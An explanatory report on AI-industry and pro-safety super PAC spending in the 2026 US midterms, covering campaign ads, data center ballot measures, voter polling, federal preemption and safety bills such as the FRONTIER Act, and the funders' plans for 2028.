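In the Texas races, the networks' ads focused on other subjects. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, ran an ad presenting Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight." The closest the ad came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China." The group's television ad for Jessica Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation," back law enforcement and make life more affordable.

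Public First's super PACs did much the same. Their ad for Republican Carlos De La Cruz was friendly to Trump, while their ad for Democrat Colin Allred was critical of him. Neither ad mentioned AI, although Allred's website had a chatbot that explained his AI policy. The chatbot was built on Anthropic's Claude and presented as his puppy. In Oregon, an ad funded by the AI industry praised Val Hoyle, a House Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma" and "fighting for local jobs." News Times (2026) found the text very generic.

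The networks' nonprofits were more willing to talk about AI. Public First Action mentioned AI in ads praising Josh Gottheimer and Byron Donalds, and Leading the Future's nonprofit paid influencers to promote the technology. WIRED (2026) described an Instagram video in which a family and children's sports influencer explained how AI helps her stay organized. Many influencers don't disclose who is paying them.

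Nonprofits can do only a limited amount of election work, which gave them a legal reason to run ads about AI policy. An ad is easier to count as non-election work if it is about AI policy than if it is about a candidate's loyalty to Trump.

### Why would an AI group advertise about Trump?

An AI group wants a candidate's vote on future AI bills, so its ads can use any message that helps her get elected. Suppose a primary has 1,000 undecided voters. Ten of them care most about AI, and 300 want to know who is closest to Trump. An ad about AI that wins over all ten gains fewer votes than an ad about Trump that wins over 15 of the 300.

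The AI groups were also following the year's common practice of mentioning Trump in ads. Trump came up in 55 percent of broadcast television airings in congressional races from January 2025, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). Among ads supporting Republican candidates, the share was over 70 percent.

Leading the Future had an extra reason to avoid mentioning AI, since polls suggested that its position was unpopular. Public First's position was popular, but few voters considered AI their most important issue. The main exception among the super PACs' ads was Leading the Future's opening attack on Alex Bores's AI law, which was partly a warning to other legislators.

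The obvious objection is that voters can't tell from the ads what the funders are fighting over. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising that supported Gober in his primary, without telling voters why it was involved. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups were "expecting a return on that investment."

If Gober wins because Republicans think he will fight for Trump, the funders also can't credibly claim his victory as evidence that Republicans want light AI regulation.

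The networks can fairly say that they don't hide their aims from anyone who asks. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC that it was important to settle the rules for AI "now and urgently," and Brad Carson of Public First said companies couldn't release AI models "into the wild with no government concern." Some candidates were open about AI too. Steinmann's website, for example, has a section on cutting regulation to beat China in AI. And most political ads, whoever pays for them, mention only the candidate's most popular qualities.

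But that answer leaves voters to do the research themselves. Outside groups tried to make this easier. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched a tracker called AI Money Watch, according to Common Dreams. The Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) is a library of ads from ten groups, though it can't include every digital ad. Reporters and rival campaigns are the most likely users of both.

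### Candidates did talk about data centers

Campaigns and other outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and August on ads that mentioned data centers, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), which used figures from the ad tracking firm AdImpact. The ads covered races for governor, House and Senate. Slightly more than $22 million supported Republicans, and more than $21 million supported Democrats.

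Both parties made largely the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills. Both AI networks supported Donalds, but the PAC Friends of Byron Donalds spent over $2.5 million on an ad for him that promised to protect Florida from data centers that "jack up utility rates."

About $32 million of the $45 million went into races for governor, which makes sense because states and localities, not Congress, decide where data centers can go. In Georgia, six ads attacked Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor, citing data centers as evidence of alleged corruption. He lost his runoff in June.

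Data centers were a growing but still small subject of political advertising. Koltai reports that political advertising for the 2026 elections had passed $11 billion by late October. Even if spending on data center ads tripled after August, it would have been a little over 1 percent of that total.

### What was on the ballot on November 3?

Opponents of data center development won 40 of the 41 local contests in which voters decided questions about data centers. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or allowed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centers and other industrial projects.

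The measures varied widely in how strict and how binding they were. Ohio had 21 of them. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities banned all data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Nevada voters refused to open one valley to data centers. Some of the seven Illinois measures were advisory, so officials may ignore them.

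The 40-out-of-41 result crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said the places that voted for restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans. Members of Congress are further apart. Newsweek scored them from 1, for a skeptic of data centers, to 5, for a booster, and Republicans averaged 3.64 while Democrats averaged 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

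But the 41 contests aren't representative of the country. Ohio and Illinois held 28 of them, and a community is more likely to vote on data centers if someone has proposed one nearby and residents have organized against it. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate because some areas still want the investment.

### What did voters say they wanted?

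Polls suggest the unease was nonetheless national. The table's figures come from a Politico article reproduced in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026); from NPR, Rouhandeh and Trapnell; and from two reports on voter surveys, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

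| 2026 | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Politico | Two-thirds wanted lawmakers either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for it |
| June | Reuters/Ipsos | 77 percent worried that data centers raise electricity costs; two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans would oppose one in their community |
| September | Voter survey reported by Gold | Half said AI is moving too fast |
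| September | CNN | More than 75 percent had fears or concerns about AI's growth |
| October | Bowling Green State University, Ohio only | 71 percent favored a temporary ban on building new data centers |
| October | Voter survey reported by Mousicos | More than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI |

The wording of the questions limits what these results show. Politico's two-thirds figure combines people who want strict rules with people who want only "broad principles," and Leading the Future could plausibly describe its national framework that way. People can answer "too fast" without supporting any particular law. The Ohio question is the most concrete, but it is about construction rather than what AI systems may do.

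Job loss was another common worry. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared they would spend years and go into debt learning a trade, only for AI to take the jobs. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, reported concern about job security across party lines.

### What decided their votes?

After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked people what had driven their vote. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

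This appears to conflict with a Wall Street Journal poll, reported by In These Times, in which 56 percent of voters called data centers a key issue in deciding their vote for Congress. But the two polls probably asked different kinds of questions. A voter can call data centers, prices, health care and Trump all key issues, but if she has to name the one that drove her vote, she will usually choose something other than data centers.

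The 1 percent figure could understate the effect of AI. A voter who chose the cost of living may have been thinking about her electricity bill, which candidates in both parties had spent months blaming on data centers. And 1 percent of voters could also matter in a close race. If they would otherwise have split evenly but all chose the same candidate, the margin would move by one point.

Chow concluded that anger over data centers helped fuel the Democratic victories. That anger may have helped in particular places, such as Ohio, where Sherrod Brown's side called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers." Cygnal's result makes it unlikely to have been a main cause nationally. Utah's June primary is evidence against it at the local level too. State legislator Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge proposed data center. Moore declined to oppose the project, talked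 about national security and local input, and won, according to Axios.

### How did AI money become a liability?

In Politico's May poll, respondents choosing between imaginary candidates were much less likely to pick one whose backers wanted looser AI regulation. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), by October voters in key states saw AI campaign money as more toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby whose spending had already divided Democrats.

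People who answer polls like these are told where the money comes from, but people who saw the networks' ads generally weren't. AI money therefore hurts a candidate mainly if an opponent brings it up. Opponents had good reason to do so in 2026, because advocacy groups and campaign staffers pressed Democrats to refuse it, and some candidates who ran against the technology industry made a point of rejecting its money.

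Annie Andrews's Senate campaign in South Carolina attacked Senator Darline Graham over data centers and AI money on a website called Data Center Darline (2026). The site quoted Graham as saying, "I just said I'm for data centers." It said she had supported a bill with nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for them, and cited a $2.8 billion project in Spartanburg that residents were fighting in court. Under the heading "Follow the money," it said a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million to help her, and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors.

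The site was online by late September. Leading the Future's data center committee then spent another $2.5 million on Graham, which gave Andrews a larger figure to cite. Graham lost, but it is hard to separate the nickname's effect from that of her party's bad year.

A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving $500,000 to Leading the Future's network, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They also reported that the network had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, reported that even the industry's richest figures were holding back money because it might hurt candidates more than it helped.

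Sam Altman made his remark about political spending in an interview with Politico, days after the public learned that Brockman had dropped his second $25 million. InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, has a page title that means "This is clearly not working." Charles (2026) put it more strongly in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Altman isn't a neutral judge, because the staff complaints about Brockman's donations gave him reason to distance OpenAI from the donations whether or not the ads were winning votes. He also spoke a month before the general election.

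Tomorrow Together, a Democratic PAC that favors AI regulation, bought $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). Both senators lost. The Republican committee that runs Senate campaigns had warned the technology industry in a memo that a defeat for Husted would make politicians everywhere wary of data centers. Leading the Future had hoped to create the same kind of deterrence, but this time it would affect politicians who support the industry.

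### Do opponents of data centers want AI safety rules?

Hashim and Irwin argue that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation" and that no amount of PAC money can overcome this. The polls support a weaker version of the first claim. The ballot measures add little evidence for it, because people mostly opposed data centers for reasons largely unrelated to the safety of AI models.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' objections to data centers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organizer in El Paso, Texas, says rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers." A company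 could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power and giving up its tax breaks, without changing how it tests its models.

Public First wants whistleblower protections and early warning to the authorities about advanced AI. A town's ban on data centers provides neither, and the company can train the same model elsewhere.

Concerns about data centers and AI do overlap somewhat, though. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Persily thought broader anxiety about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, but warned against dismissing their complaints about water and electricity as irrational. Mamo heard voters who weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was moving too fast for them to control, and a data center may be the only part of AI such voters get to vote on.

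Local control is probably the issue on which Public First can best appeal to voters. A voter who wants her town to decide about a data center may also dislike a federal law that overrides her state's AI rules. But she could just as easily want a construction ban, which neither network supports. Anthropic, Public First Action's best-known donor, needs data centers to train and run Claude, so a national halt to building them would hurt it as well as OpenAI.

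## Has the spending changed AI law?

By early December 2026, Congress had neither overridden state AI laws nor passed a federal law on AI safety. The two big networks had spent $64 million on federal races, but neither had the law it wanted. The bills did change a great deal between 2025 and 2026, mostly toward the stronger safety rules the smaller network had asked for.

### The attempts to override state laws

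The broadest attempt to change AI law came before any of the AI super PACs existed. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and it set no federal safety rules in their place. Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the ban, and Anthropic had opposed it.

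Senator Ted Cruz was still interested in a moratorium on state AI laws that autumn but hadn't said which bill might include it, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). President Trump wanted it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A letter published by Sen. Markey's office urged Senate Democrats to oppose the whole defense bill if it included the moratorium. Republican leaders removed the provision. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Senate majority leader John Thune, who called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in."

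In December 2025 Trump tried an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and on conditions attached to federal money. Democrats responded with bills, including one from Ed Markey that would have barred the administration from spending federal funds to carry out the order, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025). A March 2026 House bill, which Brian Schatz also filed in the Senate, would have prohibited federal preemption of state AI laws altogether, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

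| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year ban, later cut to five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Defense bill | Similar ban | Republican leaders dropped it |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Pressure through courts and funding | Signed, but repeals no state law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year ban on laws about developing AI models | Sponsors revised it |
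| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Narrower preemption | In House committees |
| September 2026 | Draft by Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Would override state laws | No text published by mid-September |

Unlike the ban proposed in 2025, the June draft by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have put much of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law. Large developers would have had to publish their safety plans, hire licensed outside auditors and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation.

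In return, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. That would have affected New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 most. States could still regulate how companies sell and use AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes over the boundary. For example, a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not.

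Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's parts on advanced AI, with narrower preemption and tighter auditing rules. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called it "meaningfully better" in *What They’re Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

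Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was less favorable, objecting that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Brad Carson of Public First co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Public First lists both issues among its priorities. By November, Trahan had moved toward letting stricter state laws stand.

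The Senate draft went furthest on safety. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws. Negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

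### How much do the two sides agree?

Both networks say they could accept a single federal standard. In the article reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework." Carson said in the same article that if Washington found a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order."

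Public First would give up state laws only in exchange for strong federal rules, while Leading the Future leaves open how strong those rules would have to be.

Anthropic's position is close to Public First's. The Senate draft combined a power to block dangerous models, which Anthropic had asked for, with the override of state laws that Leading the Future wanted. Whether Anthropic or Leading the Future would support the combination depends on details the senators hadn't settled, such as which state laws it would override.

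Meta's position is harder to determine, because it cited state legislation as the reason for its PACs, not any of these bills. Federal preemption could help Meta, but if it covered only laws on developing advanced models, many of the state laws Meta dislikes would remain, including those on teenagers and social media.

### How would election money change a law?

Campaign spending can change AI law most directly by changing who votes on it. Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) accuses Leading the Future of doing this by buying politicians who will "kill AI safeguards." If it worked, the evidence would be in roll-call votes, where a member whom the money helped elect would vote differently from how the defeated candidate would have. In Manhattan that difference would probably be small, because Micah Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law as Alex Bores.

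Money can also give a group access to members and their staff while they write a bill. That access should show up in the text, for example as an exemption that matches a request only a donor had made. The changes to the FRONTIER Act do follow requests from outside groups, but many of those groups, including Public Knowledge, work on policy and don't run large election campaigns. The changes are therefore weak evidence that groups had to donate to be heard.

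The cheapest way to influence a law is to make legislators afraid of being attacked, a method Leading the Future borrowed from Fairshake. If the method works, AI bills should have become rarer or weaker after the attacks began, especially those from members who could lose a primary rather than members in safe seats.

These effects could not yet have shown up in a vote on preemption. The only clear recorded vote was 99 to 1 in July 2025, weeks before Leading the Future registered with the FEC. The newcomers whom the networks supported in 2026 won't vote until January 2027.

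Bill sponsorship offers a little evidence in the meantime. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, three from each party: Obernolte, Trahan, Erin Houchin, Scott Peters, Scott Franklin and Suhas Subramanyam. Leading the Future did not spend $1 million or more on any of them. The network did support Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill for an AI "kill switch," which is not light regulation.

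AnthroPAC's donations don't correspond to bill sponsorship either. It gave $3,500 each to Obernolte, who wants some preemption, and Ted Lieu, who sponsored the March bill to forbid preemption. Both men had taken those positions before AnthroPAC made its first known donation, so its money can't be the reason they took them.

### Did crypto's money buy a law?

AI donors were following the crypto industry's successful example from 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The crypto super PAC Fairshake put about $200 million into that year's elections, according to CNBC. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. A second bill, covering the wider crypto market, had made significant progress by July 2026.

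The order of events and some of the votes fit the industry's story. The stablecoin bill passed the Senate 68 to 30 with the support of 18 Democrats, including Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. Fairshake's network had spent about $10 million supporting each of them in 2024. More than half of the 18 hadn't been on the ballot that year, so crypto's 2024 money can't have elected them. They may have wanted to avoid losing as Sherrod Brown did after crypto groups spent against him, or they may have thought stablecoins needed rules.

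But the law had other causes that were at least as strong. Trump had campaigned on making the United States a center for crypto, his family had crypto businesses, and his party had won both chambers of Congress. The House had passed a broad crypto bill with 71 Democratic votes in May 2024, months before most of Fairshake's spending, although Katie Porter, whom Fairshake opposed, had already lost her Senate primary.

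Brown's defeat is the industry's favorite example, since he chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of crypto. But he would have lost the chair even if he had kept his seat, because Republicans finished with 53 seats and would still have had a majority without his.

Crypto money probably made the law somewhat easier to pass, particularly by making Democrats reluctant to oppose it. But it probably wasn't decisive, because the Congress elected in 2024 was unlikely to reject the law even without that money.

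The same method is harder to apply to AI. Few voters had strong feelings about stablecoins, while most have heard of AI and many worry about its effect on their jobs or electricity bills. Crypto's critics also had no network with tens of millions of dollars to defend a legislator under attack, as Public First did for Bores.

The stablecoin industry also asked Congress for something different, rules that would make its products more respectable, whereas the AI industry proposed in 2025 that Congress override laws states had already passed. That gave governors and state attorneys general of both parties a reason to fight the proposal. In his letter, Markey describes a "massive, bipartisan coalition" of such officials.

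### Did the attacks frighten other legislators?

In public, members of Congress seem undeterred by the AI industry's spending. In June 2026, just before the Manhattan primary, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that a growing number of Democrats were introducing bills to regulate AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described five influential progressives openly challenging AI money. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive, had written in March that Democrats who took AI money would "lose authority and trust," in a post reproduced by WCBM, a radio station.

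Those politicians are poor test cases, because Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders can raise their own money and gain from fighting Silicon Valley. The FRONTIER Act is better evidence. Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored the bill, which would require audits of AI companies, a month after Bores lost. But the bill kept some preemption, so it may not have been likely to provoke Leading the Future.

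The states offer mixed evidence:

- **Illinois:** Legislators passed SB 315, the AI safety bill, after Leading the Future and Meta had both spent money in the state's March primaries.
- **New York:** Hochul got legislators to weaken the RAISE Act after Leading the Future had named Bores as a target. But companies had also lobbied for changes, and matching California's law is an ordinary thing for a governor to want.
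- **Florida:** Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" failed in 2026, the year Leading the Future promised $5 million to help elect his successor. But Trump opposed state AI laws too, and Florida Republicans had more to fear from him than from a super PAC.

New York is the most likely case of influence. It suggests that the threat of spending may weaken bills more easily than it stops them, an effect that a count of new bills would not show.

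Researchers could test whether fear of the spending affected state legislators by grouping them by how safe their seats are and comparing the AI bills they sponsored before and after the campaign against Bores began. If fear mattered, legislators with close primaries should have sponsored fewer or weaker bills afterward, while those in safe seats continued as before. The comparison would work best in states that didn't pass a major AI law during that period, since passing one also reduces the need for new bills.

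The threat also produced opposition that might not otherwise have existed. QuitGPT says on its campaign site, *Bleeding the Future*, that more than 50 grassroots organizations are asking politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. Bot Mutiny reported that Bores told Sledge the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Bores has an interest in saying so, but the campaign seems unlikely to have made AI less prominent.

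Events unrelated to elections probably changed the bills more than the spending did. Carson, who had good reason to credit his own network, told CNBC that he saw more AI legislation as people learned what powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos could do. In September, Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency." Reuters reported the terms of the Senate draft the same day.

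Despite the urgency, Congress didn't pass an AI law. Cruz had already canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

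### What can the new Congress pass?

After Democrats take over both chambers on January 3, a bill that preempts state AI laws without setting federal safety rules will have little chance of passing. Republican Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do," but he will lose the power he has as House majority leader to help decide what the House votes on. Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing."

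Lieu didn't rule out a federal standard. He noted that many Democrats had backed a children's online safety bill that set a federal minimum for privacy. The open question is therefore whether a federal AI law would let states set stricter rules.

Democrats can't pass an AI safety bill without Republican votes. A gain of seven seats would give them 54 in the Senate, six short of the 60 that most bills need. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With 54 senators and the 258 House members that NBC projected, Democrats would need votes from 13 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives.

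In the obvious bargain, Trump would get some preemption of state AI laws and Democrats would get safety rules that he would otherwise veto. Democrats don't have to accept a bad version, but a stalemate would leave the country without a federal power to block dangerous models, which no single state could easily replace.

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That could make a deal easier for Democrats to accept, since it would prevent the gap in regulation that worries them most.

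Lawmakers who want to regulate AI disagree on how far to go. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but "guardrails" could mean anything from Sanders's ban to the audits in the FRONTIER Act. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majority thinks the growth of AI demands action, but doesn't suggest that the party has settled on a bill.

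Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Democrats follow seniority, Maria Cantwell will lead the Senate Commerce Committee and Frank Pallone the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the panels most likely to write a federal standard. Both have already received money from AnthroPAC.

### What are the funders planning for 2028?

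Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* that Anthropic is hiring someone to build a team that will work directly with presidential candidates. According to the job description, the new hire will identify each party's likely candidates, offer candidates and their advisers AI policy education "on equal terms," and prepare Anthropic's executives to talk to them. The work will continue through the party platforms, the conventions and the transition to a new administration.

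The same person will run Anthropic's political funding program, so candidates who come for a policy briefing will be dealing with the office that handles the company's political money, even if nobody mentions the money. AnthroPAC's own contributions are capped and would matter very little to a presidential campaign.

Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonpartisan group that studies corporate political spending, told Forlini that he hadn't seen a company set up such a formal program before. He described it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off" regulation. "Shaping" fits Anthropic's record better, given the rules it has asked for. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy firm, saw the program as the start of a relationship with whoever enters the White House in 2029.

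Anthropic has practical reasons to want that relationship whatever happens to AI law. It is preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and its dispute with the Pentagon is unresolved. OpenAI is advertising for someone to lead its work with Congress. Leading the Future has enough money left to start spending on the 2028 primaries without new donations.
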